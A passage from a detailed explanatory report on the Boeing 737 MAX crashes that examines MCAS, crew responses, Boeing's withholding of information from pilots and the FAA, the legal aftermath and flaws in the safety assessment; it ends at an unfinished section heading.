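so the air was pressing almost twice as hard. The other load comes from the pilots' own pulling. The raised elevators press the rear of the tail down, and because the stabilizer pivots, this also pushes its front edge up, which is the nose-down direction, and the wheel has to work against it. The harder the crew pulled to keep the nose up, the harder it became to fix the trim that was forcing them to pull.

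Pilots can break this circle by easing off the column, letting the nose drop, turning the wheel while the load is light and then pulling again. Older 737 manuals described the technique. The aircraft loses height during it, and the crew must let the nose drop when they are already struggling to hold it up. The Ethiopian pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. When both pulled, the nose rose to as much as 7 degrees above the horizon, and when only one did, it fell to as much as 2 degrees below.

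The aircraft was flying fast because its engines stayed close to take-off power for most of the flight. Normally the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines automatically, would have taken its climb setting from the flight management computer. That computer rejected the speed data because the readings from the two sides differed too much, and it stopped sending commands. The autothrottle stayed armed but did nothing. The only sign was a small display that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1", the normal climb mode. The pilots called out the speed to each other more than once, but they did not pull the thrust levers back by hand, which they could have done at any time.

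At 4:20 the captain asked the first officer to pull with him again, and the cockpit voice recorder recorded a click that sounded like the cutout switches moving. About 32 seconds before impact, the crew was trimming electrically again. They also tried to engage the autopilot, which has a 5-pound limit for force on the column. Restoring power made sense if they wanted to use the trim motor, and holding the thumb switch then might have saved the aircraft, because MCAS cannot act while a pilot is trimming. The captain pressed the switch briefly twice. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS moved the stabilizer another 1.3 units nose-down.

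The pilots' pull then eased from 100 to 78 pounds for a few seconds, and the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below. They pulled harder, but not enough to stop the dive. The Ethiopian report gives the final force as up to 110 pounds in its summary and up to 180 in its narrative. When the recording ended, the aircraft was flying at 500 knots and descending at more than 33,000 feet a minute.

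### How long the crews had, and what they had to do

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would react immediately to a wrong trim movement. The three crews did not react as Boeing assumed, and each reacted differently.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MCAS command to cutout | Roughly 3 to 4 minutes | Crew never used the switches | 38 seconds |
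| First MCAS command to the end | Landed safely | About 9 minutes | 3 minutes 44 seconds |
| Step 1: find the instruments that were right | Yes | Asked the controller for altitude and speed | Captain kept flying on the faulty side |
| Step 2: trim back to balance | Yes | Yes, until the last minute or so | Only in part |
| Step 3: cut the power and leave it off | Yes, after restoring it once | No | Yes, but restored it |
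| Step 4: trim with the hand wheel | Yes | Not reached | Tried and failed |

The nine minutes for Lion Air 610 are an estimate that adds up three periods in the NTSB's sequence of events: the first rounds of trimming, almost two minutes with the flaps out, and six minutes of repeated commands. The Ethiopian times come from the flight recorder.

Reaction speed alone did not decide the outcome, since the crew that used the switches within 38 seconds died and the crew that needed several minutes survived. The Ethiopian crew had to complete step 2 before step 3, and the later they did so, the more the growing airspeed hindered them.

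### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's transport minister said in April 2019 that the pilots had repeatedly followed Boeing's procedures and still could not control the aircraft. The final report took the same view, naming MCAS alone as the probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report as calling the activation "unrecoverable".

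The NTSB accepted that MCAS had caused the accident but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine thrust. It published its comments itself (NTSB, 2022) because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. The French bureau, the BEA, which had read out the aircraft's recorders for the Ethiopians, also objected. In *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023), the BEA held that the crew's actions and poor coordination had played a part, particularly before MCAS first activated.

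The Ethiopian report's timeline contains much of the evidence for these criticisms. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot with the stick shaker running. He raised the flaps without knowing what was wrong, which allowed MCAS to start. When MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, he trimmed against it for two. The crew left the engines near take-off power with the overspeed clacker sounding, and they restored the trim power although the FAA's directive had told pilots to leave it off. The caution light had pointed to the left vane from the fourth second, but the crew did not look into it for about four minutes. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked in safety at Delta Air Lines and Airbus, as regretting that the Ethiopian investigators had not explored why the crew "failed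 to take meaningful action".

That phrase is unfair to the first officer, who suggested the cutout switches twice within 40 seconds of the first MCAS command. The crew also had false information for most of the flight. The captain's display marked normal speeds as dangerously slow, which would discourage a pilot from reducing thrust. The autothrottle had stopped working without any alert. The caution light was for the vane's heater, not its reading, so even a prompt check would have led the crew to a checklist about ice. When the first officer tried the trim wheel, it did not work as the procedure said it would.

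National interests do not explain the disagreement very well. Ethiopia had a state-owned airline to protect, and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft. But the BEA is from France, the home of Airbus, and had no obvious reason to defend Boeing, Airbus's main competitor, although a French company helped make the engines.

Another crew had already recovered from the same fault, and the flight recorder data suggest that the Ethiopian pilots could have done so by pressing the thumb switches for longer before they cut power to the trim motor, and possibly again in the last half minute. Their mistakes still belong in the explanation of the accident, along with the reasons for them. The NTSB wrote in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of any human error, but the MAX's design allowed one short correction with the thumb switch to leave two pilots pulling against the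 aircraft with all their strength.

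## What pilots, airlines and the regulator were not told

The Lion Air pilots could not have found MCAS in their handbook, because Boeing had removed it from the 737 MAX operations manual more than two and a half years before the crash, with the FAA's permission. The omission resulted from a promise Boeing had made to airlines about training.

### The promise of no simulator training

Pilots who move from one version of an aircraft to another need what the FAA calls differences training, which it grades from Level A to Level E. At Level A, pilots read a bulletin or marked pages of the manual and take no test. At Level B, they take a lecture or a computer course and then a short test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

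Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 NG to need no more than Level B training for the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in May 2013 Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open risks. One was that the training might exceed 16 hours or Level B, and Teal mentioned an autopilot change required by MCAS as a possible cause. He later told the committee's staff that Level B had been "a design objective".

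Simulator training is expensive for an airline because it takes pilots out of the schedule, and few MAX simulators existed when the aircraft entered service. It would also have cost Boeing money. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines, which flies only 737s, a discount of $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, which put $150 million at risk. Boeing was probably more worried about sales. An airline with hundreds of 737 pilots had a good reason to choose the MAX over the Airbus A320 if those pilots could switch after a computer course, but much less reason if they all needed simulator training.

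Mark Forkner, who became Boeing's 737 chief technical pilot in 2015 and dealt with the FAA on manuals and training, was the person most exposed to this pressure. In one message he joked that if the MAX lost Level B, people would blame him for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars. In 2017 Lion Air considered simulator sessions for its MAX pilots. Messages that Boeing later gave to Congress show Forkner insulting the airline to a colleague and trying to talk Lion Air out of the sessions. The sessions might not have covered MCAS, since instructors teach from the manual and MCAS was no longer in it.

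### From a light on the panel to a deleted entry

A Boeing design memo from November 2012 included a mock-up of the flight control panel with an MCAS light. The light would have come on when MCAS failed to act, so it would have stayed off on both accident flights, where MCAS acted when it should not have. But pilots would have asked what the light was for, and Boeing would have had to explain it in the manual.

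In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. An entry in Boeing's tracking database listed the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", through changes to manuals and training. The proposed solution was to drop the name and call the function "revised speed trim". According to the minutes, presenting MCAS as new could bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee who approved work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan. The group also made sure that a presentation to the European regulator would match it.

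Boeing also dropped the separate warning light for MCAS failures. According to notes from a May 2014 meeting, an MCAS failure would count as minor if a cockpit alert told the crew about it and major if not. The notes include the question of whether Boeing could leave the failure unannounced, because "after all, what would the crew do?" Boeing settled on using the existing speed trim failure light, although the same notes described the speed trim system as "not all that reliable".

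Boeing disputes the House committee's reading of these documents. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers by name, and as a new system, and that the database entry had ended with a decision to keep the name. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators and that calling it part of speed trim was technically correct. It also wrote that it was hard to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive. The minutes weaken Boeing's answer because they give avoiding certification work and training as the reason for the description, and do not mention helping anyone understand the aircraft.

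The description was also misleading in practice. The Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew that had never heard of MCAS would probably mistake it for speed trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster.

### The morning of 30 March 2016

At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX program approved the redesign that let MCAS act at low speed. At 11:16 the same morning, Forkner emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the operations manual and the training material. He argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying, which was a fair description of the version before the redesign. The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

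Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, defended the omission at a hearing in October 2019, saying the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without trying to "educate them on the system details". This does not justify omitting a function that a single bad vane could trigger minutes after take-off. A manual that describes every function is hard to use in an emergency, so his argument might have justified the omission if the function had worked only in steep turns at high speed. At the same hearing the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, John Hamilton, conceded that pilots wanted more information and said that Boeing would add it.

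### What the FAA knew, and which part of it

Two parts of the FAA dealt with the MAX. One, whose staff included engineers and test pilots, certified the design, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training airline pilots needed. Boeing says it told the FAA many times that it had extended MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the extended system at work in certification flights. This may well be true of the certification staff, but the Evaluation Group still had the description of MCAS from before the extension.

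The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the certification in 2019. It found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other enough. It thought the FAA's engineers would probably have asked for a formal paper on this unusual use of the stabilizer if they had fully understood MCAS. Boeing and the FAA wrote 88 such papers for the MAX, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The panel also wanted the Evaluation Group, which sets the training, more closely involved in certification so that it would hear about design changes.

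In November 2016 Forkner saw MCAS act at low speed while flying a MAX simulator. He told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, since nobody had told the two of them. Forkner did not then tell the Evaluation Group about this. In January 2017 he asked it to delete MCAS from another document, the table of differences between the NG and the MAX. The group's final report, in July 2017, set the training at Level B and did not mention MCAS.

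### The alert that did not work

Boeing also knew, but did not disclose, that the angle-of-attack disagree alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert puts a message on both pilots' displays when the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It was standard on the NG, and Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX. But the supplier's display software mistakenly linked the alert to an optional dial showing the angle of attack, so it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought the dial, which about four in five had not.

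Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that its engineers found the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. According to the statement, a review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, because pilots do not need it to fly the aircraft, and Boeing scheduled the repair for the next update of the display software, planned for 2020. In the meantime it kept delivering aircraft with the fault. It told the FAA and the airlines only after Lion Air 610 had crashed, more than a year after its engineers found the error. Boeing said that its senior leaders had not known until then either.

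The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and its checklist contained no action for the crew. But it would have pointed to the angle-of-attack vanes, when everything else in the cockpit showed only the effects of a faulty one. On Lion Air's aircraft, it would probably have been most useful to the engineers on the ground. After the flight of 28 October, they treated the captain's reports as separate faults. A message about the vanes in the log would have given them an obvious place to start. For this reason, the Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among their nine contributing factors.

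Boeing's view of the alert as an optional aid also depended on an assumption about the vanes that MCAS had made outdated. A bad vane caused false warnings and instrument errors on the NG, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the stabilizer.

### "A known procedure"

Boeing's main defense is that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. If it misfired, the stabilizer would move without a command, as in any trim runaway, and every 737 pilot memorizes how to stop one. Boeing told the House committee that its engineers and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activations caused by a bad vane and judged that crews could handle them with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The Lion Air crew of 28 October handled repeated activations this way without having heard of MCAS.

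Boeing's tests gave it reason to doubt that pilots would react quickly enough. In 2012 two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer in a simulator during a wind-up turn, the maneuver for which Boeing had designed MCAS. One pilot, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft sped up beyond recovery. The engineer who reported this asked whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

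Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA saw or handled it. Boeing has found no record of sending any version to the FAA, and both Teal and the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, told the committee's staff that they had not known of the result. The turn in the test was very different from a climb after take-off, so the result does not apply directly to the accident flights. But test pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and the two in this test did not have a false stall warning shaking the control column.

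The same document rated the failure as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, if pilots had "training to recognize the runaway" and worked as a team. Boeing could argue that the existing runaway training met that condition. But the engineer's 2012 email had asked about pilots who knew about MCAS itself and were trained on it. Boeing then removed MCAS from the material that would have taught them about it.

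The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the work they can specify and leave people to handle the rest, including failures of the automation. Those failures are the hardest part of the job, and people have less practice at handling them because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge thought that people in this position need to know more about the system than ordinary operators do. She saw little sense in training them to follow fixed instructions and then relying on them to think when the instructions did not fit. The crews faced such a situation because MCAS did not behave as the runaway checklist described.

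In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, surveyed pilots of an earlier 737 model and then watched 20 airline pilots fly a simulator with its automatic functions in use. The pilots managed routine tasks well, but gaps in their understanding of the automation showed up in unusual situations with little time. Sarter and Woods later described three conditions for what they called an automation surprise: the automation acts without an immediate command, the operator does not fully understand how it behaves, and the display gives little sign of what it is doing or will do next. MCAS met all three, the second partly because Boeing chose not to tell pilots about the system, whereas the pilots in the simulator study had been taught about the functions that surprised them.

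Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, applied her research on situation awareness to the MAX in testimony to the House committee in December 2019. She argued that Boeing had left pilots without a mental model of MCAS and had expected them to respond quickly and correctly in a cockpit full of alerts. She also wanted manufacturers to test such assumptions with ordinary airline pilots, since test pilots are more skilled and better prepared.

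The reaction time that Boeing assumed also has weak support. FAA guidance allows about three or four seconds for a pilot to recognize a trim problem and respond. The international panel looked for studies behind that guidance and found none. It noted that accident records show pilots can take much longer.

The three flights give only weak evidence of how much the missing information mattered, because so few crews were involved. The Ethiopian crew, the only one that had been warned about MCAS, used the cutout switches minutes sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived, and the other Lion Air crew never used them. Knowing about MCAS seems to have helped the Ethiopian pilots recognize the problem, but the warning did not teach them to trim back fully before cutting power to the trim motor, or how stiff the hand wheel would become at high speed. Pilots learn these things through practice, which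 Boeing had promised airlines their pilots would not need.

Simulator sessions might not have taught pilots how hard the manual trim wheel could be to turn. Boeing acknowledged in May 2019 that the software it supplied for MAX simulators did not reproduce some flight conditions correctly, reportedly including the force needed to turn the wheel.

### The 2021 agreement and the chief technical pilot

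In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day, it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which put off the prosecution for three years and required the department to drop the charge after that if Boeing kept certain promises. Boeing was to pay about $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty to the government, just over $2.5 billion in total.

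Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Evaluation Group about the speeds at which MCAS could act. The admission did not cover MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane or the 2013 plan. The Justice Department wrote that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not helped with it. The House committee had already described a wider effort to play down MCAS. Boeing had recorded that effort in its own database, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA had approved it.

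Prosecutors charged only Forkner, accusing him of misleading the FAA to defraud the airlines that bought the MAX. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the low-speed extension, and that his chat message was about a malfunctioning simulator. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation.

The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove a scheme to defraud, but nobody seriously claims that the Evaluation Group had the facts. A company can also admit to a deception for which a jury will not convict one employee, especially when his best defense is that the company kept him uninformed.

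### Breach, plea and dismissal

Families of the victims had asked the court to set aside the 2021 agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without the consultation that the Crime Victims' Rights Act requires. Boeing had admitted deceiving the FAA, but nobody had yet established that the deception led to the deaths. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, found that it had. According to the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the judge reasoned that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes.

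This is the strongest official finding on the harm caused by withholding the information, but a judge made it in a ruling on the families' legal status, and no jury tested it. It is more persuasive for Lion Air 610, whose crew knew nothing about MCAS, than for Ethiopian 302, where the result depends on how good the training would have been.

O'Connor also found that the Justice Department had violated the families' rights, but said in early 2023 that he had no power to give them a remedy. That December the Fifth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, called their challenge premature.

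On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement, chiefly by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, objecting to the court's small role in overseeing Boeing's compliance and to a diversity requirement in the choice of an outside monitor.

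In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and offered Boeing an agreement not to prosecute. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) gives the terms as a $243.6 million fine, $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs, and $444.5 million for the families, divided evenly among the victims. The families' money comes to about $1.28 million for each person who died. Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in an acquittal and leave Boeing with no further punishment.

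Forkner's acquittal gives that argument some weight, but the case against Boeing was stronger than the one against him. Boeing had signed an admission of the facts, accepted in 2021 that prosecutors could use it in court if the agreement failed, and since offered to plead guilty.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to block it for that reason. In 2023 he had said that Boeing's crime might properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in US history.

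Thirty-one families appealed, according to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal and that dozens more did not oppose it. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit unanimously rejected the appeal, as WTOP News reported in *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). According to the Justice Department's page about the case, the court found that Boeing's breach in 2024 had ended the 2021 agreement, leaving nothing in it to challenge. The court also found that prosecutors had met their duty to consult the families about the 2025 deal, and that it had no power under the victims' rights law to review the dismissal itself.

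Cassell, who represents the losing side, calls this a bait-and-switch because the same court told the families in 2023 that they were too early. The court's stated reason was the breach, not a missed deadline. The practical effect is still as he describes it, since a judge found that the government had violated the families' rights in 2021 and they never received a remedy. The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

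### The civil trials

Boeing settled nearly all the families' lawsuits privately. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and in return the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. The trials that followed were therefore about how much money a family should receive, and the jurors did not have to decide who at Boeing had known what. At one trial, Boeing's lawyer Dan Webb said the exact amount was the only point in dispute, according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*.

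| Trial | Who sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Husband of a passenger on Ethiopian 302 | $28.45 million |
| January 2026 | Family of a victim | Settled after the second day |
| May 2026 | Family of Samya Stumo, 24, killed on Ethiopian 302 | $49.5 million |
| May 2026 | LOT Polish Airlines | Jury found for Boeing |
| August 2026 | Family of Michael Ryan, a UN employee killed on Ethiopian 302 | $29 million |

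CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) reported the most recent award. At that time, two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash remained, and the last lawsuit over the Lion Air crash had ended in late February.

LOT's case was different because it depended on what Boeing had said. The airline accused Boeing of fraud and false statements about the MAX, and claimed $250 million for business lost during the grounding. It was the first airline to take such a claim to trial, according to Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026). A Seattle jury found Boeing not liable.

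The juries in the Forkner and LOT cases both considered claims that someone had deceived the MAX's customers, and both found for the defense. Neither verdict undoes Boeing's 2021 admissions, which concerned the FAA. To win compensation, an airline has to prove that it relied on something false and lost money as a result, which is harder than showing that Boeing left MCAS out of a manual.

Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air claim that Boeing overstated the MAX's safety to sell them the aircraft. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that they have asked a federal judge in Washington State to order a former Boeing executive to answer questions under oath. They say the executive knows what the company's leaders heard while Boeing was developing the aircraft.

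## How a design with one sensor passed its safety assessment

Boeing could let MCAS rely on a single angle-of-attack vane because it had rated a false activation of MCAS as a "major" failure, the second-lowest of the four ratings that engineers use. The rules let one broken part cause a major failure. Boeing chose that rating because it assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft within seconds.

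### The four ratings

The FAA requires a manufacturer to show that an airliner stays safe when its equipment fails, and the worse a failure's consequences, the rarer the failure has to be. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function could go wrong and rate the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The rating sets how reliable the equipment must be, and engineers check the design against that target, for example with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. If the rating is too low, the design can be unsafe even when every later calculation is correct.

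| Rating | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Less control or less backup, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | A crew near its limits, possibly a few deaths | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹), and never from a single failure |

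European guidance sets out this scale in full, and American manufacturers commonly use it too. The FAA's own guidance dated from 1988 and was coarser. An advisory group recommended updating it in 2001, but the FAA had not done so when it certified the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification, complained in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the delay let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance".

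The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

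The ban on single failures applies no matter how unlikely the failure is. Where a part's failure could be catastrophic, engineers have to assume that the part breaks and show that the aircraft can still land. European regulations state the ban outright, while the FAA at the time had it in its guidance. If an MCAS failure had been rated catastrophic, Boeing could not have let one vane control the system, however reliable the vane was.

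### How Boeing arrived at "major"

The NTSB reviewed the part of Boeing's safety analysis that covered MCAS. For normal flight, Boeing had identified two hazards from MCAS acting when it should not, and rated both as major. One was MCAS moving the stabilizer to the limit of its authority, as happened on the accident flights. Boeing rated MCAS failing to act when it should have as minor.

In 2019 Boeing explained to the NTSB why it had chosen "major". Pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier. They could return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognize a runaway and follow the checklist. Behind this reasoning were four assumptions that Boeing used for the flight controls of all its models:

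1. Pilots readily recognize a movement they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot immediately acts to take the force off the column, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

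The second assumption comes from an FAA regulation on systems that make an aircraft more stable, and the third repeats the FAA's flight test guide almost word for word. According to the guide, heavy column forces after a failure do not last "for any significant duration", because the pilot will trim them away. But the Ethiopian pilots pulled with an average of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

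The third assumption mattered most, because it also covered repeated activations. A pilot who corrects each movement at once and in full never lets the error build up. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had therefore concluded that several false activations were no worse than one. The captain of Lion Air 610 responded more than 20 times in the way Boeing expected. His first officer then reversed only a tenth of an MCAS movement, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain reversed less than a tenth of the first movement on his flight. Boeing's analysis did not account for pilots who corrected too little, and the review panel wanted manufacturers to test such cases.

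### Testing the pilots without the sensor failure

Boeing tested its assumptions in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose go down, and felt the column get heavier.

Boeing told the NTSB that the tests measured how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement, whatever had caused it. The engineers therefore did not feed a false angle of attack into the simulator. A false angle would also have set off the stick shaker and the alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. Without these, the pilots had only the stabilizer movement to deal with. On Ethiopian 302, the stick shaker had been running for 76 seconds when MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The written safety assessment of the stabilizer trim also left out the other alerts, so nobody at Boeing had examined the combined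 effects of a bad vane in the cockpit.

The choice of pilots also made the tests easier. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how failures would affect a crew, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that these pilots do not represent airline pilots. The simulator's manual trim wheel also lacked realistic resistance, so it could not have shown how stiff the wheel becomes when the aircraft is fast and badly out of trim.

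An FAA rule requires manufacturers to show that qualified crews can safely do their work with the equipment in the cockpit. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to that rule, and nobody designed human-factors tests for it. Boeing may have left it out because the rule covers equipment for the crew's use, and MCAS had no switch or display of its own. But a function that acts unseen on the pilots' main controls surely needs such a test more than a new button does.

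Another Boeing analysis, meant to trace how failures in one system affect others, could have exposed the problem. For the angle-of-attack vanes, Boeing's engineers examined only the worst case, in which the signal from one vane is lost and the other vane is wrong. They had already rated this as catastrophic, so they saw no need to redo the analysis when they added MCAS. The analysis therefore left out a milder and much more common failure, in which a single vane is wrong. That failure had been a nuisance on earlier 737s, but MCAS made it dangerous.

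The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss. When a manufacturer updates an existing model, the FAA examines the changes and whatever they affect. The vanes were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS relied on them but did not affect them. The panel recommended that certification also examine the parts that affect a change.

### The four-second pilot

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before reacting to a failure, so that a test flight is a little more like airline flying. They usually allow one second to recognize the failure and three seconds to begin the response. The three-second figure dates back at least to a 1968 document on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

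According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test pilots into a prediction about airline pilots. For MCAS, the calculation went like this:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a stabilizer error of about one degree. MCAS takes a little over nine seconds to move the stabilizer its full 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who reacts after ten seconds has to correct an error more than twice as large as Boeing assumed.

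Earlier studies had produced evidence against the four-second figure. FAA studies of private pilots found that some took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots also found reaction times well above the guidance, even for events the pilots were expecting. The guidance allows that recognition may take longer for some failures, but manufacturers have to justify their figure only if they assume less than one second, so Boeing did not have to justify using four.

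The same thinking shaped a flight test with the stabilizer deliberately out of balance. The rule for this test uses three seconds of trim movement. Boeing used the speed at which the pilots' thumb switches move the stabilizer with the flaps up, 0.2 degrees per second, and so tested an error of 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's speed, the error would have been 0.8 degrees. Both figures are far below the 2.5 degrees that a single MCAS activation could produce.

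After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure to decide whether the repaired MAX could fly again. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had interviewed whistleblowers, reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests.

### "Hazardous" in a steep turn

Boeing's own 2012 simulator test also contradicted the four-second figure, because one of the company's pilots took more than ten seconds to react. The test took place in a wind-up turn, where Boeing rated a false activation as hazardous, one step more severe than its rating for normal flight.

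This higher rating should have meant much more reliable equipment. The FAA's flight test guide separates the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers in which airliners spend nearly all their time, from a wider operational envelope that they rarely enter. It puts the probability of being in the wider one at 1 in 1,000. Boeing multiplied the failure rate of the system by this probability, so the requirement became

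failure rate × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷

which a system meets if it fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. In normal flight, the "major" rating already demanded no more than one failure in 100,000 hours. The more serious rating therefore placed no extra demand on the equipment.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected to this step. It said the probability of 1 in 1,000 was meant to help engineers choose which maneuvers to fly in tests, and that the industry did not normally use it in safety assessments. Without it, false activations would have had to occur less than once in ten million hours, which is very hard to achieve with a single vane on the outside of an aircraft.

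Boeing's multiplication has some logic, since a failure that is dangerous only in steep turns is less of a threat if airliners almost never make them. But it works only if the failure is not dangerous during the rest of the flight, and that depends on the "major" rating and on the pilot reacting quickly.

### The pilot as the second sensor

Boeing's case for a single vane consisted of four steps:

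1. A false reading makes MCAS push the nose down.
2. The pilot notices within seconds and trims back.
3. The only effect is therefore some extra work for the crew, which is a major failure.
4. A single vane is reliable enough for a major failure.

Without the pilot's reaction in step 2, the aircraft crashes. The failure is then catastrophic, and the rules don't allow a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic. The design therefore relied on the pilot's reaction instead of a second sensor.

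Engineers would normally ask how reliable a backup is. If a false reading occurs at the rate *r* and a crew fails to recover with probability *h*, then the rate of crashes is

r × h

If *r* is one in 100,000 hours, the most that "major" allows, then keeping crashes to one in a billion hours requires an *h* of no more than 1 in 10,000. Boeing's tests used a handful of expert pilots and no false alerts, so they could not have established such a figure. Of the three crews that faced the failure in service, two crashed. Three is a small sample, but if *h* had really been 1 in 10,000, the probability of two or more crashes in three attempts would be about 3 in 100 million.

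Every airliner's safety assessment has to rely on pilots to handle some failures. When an engine fails during take-off, the aircraft swerves and the pilot has to respond within seconds. Regulators accept this because the failure is easy to recognize and airline pilots practice it regularly in simulators. The NTSB notes that FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume a correct response partly because they also have to show that their controls and warnings keep crew errors to a minimum. MCAS had no warning of its own, and airline pilots had never practiced a false activation.

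Boeing instructed its engineers to try to remove a hazard first, then to reduce it through the design or with warnings, and to rely on pilots only after that. This was stricter than the reasoning it used for MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not followed this order, and had the impression that Boeing used hazard assessments to document a finished design instead of to shape it. The review team wanted the FAA to re-examine every major hazard that is controlled mainly by the crew, in case some are actually catastrophic.

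### What the ratings allow over a year

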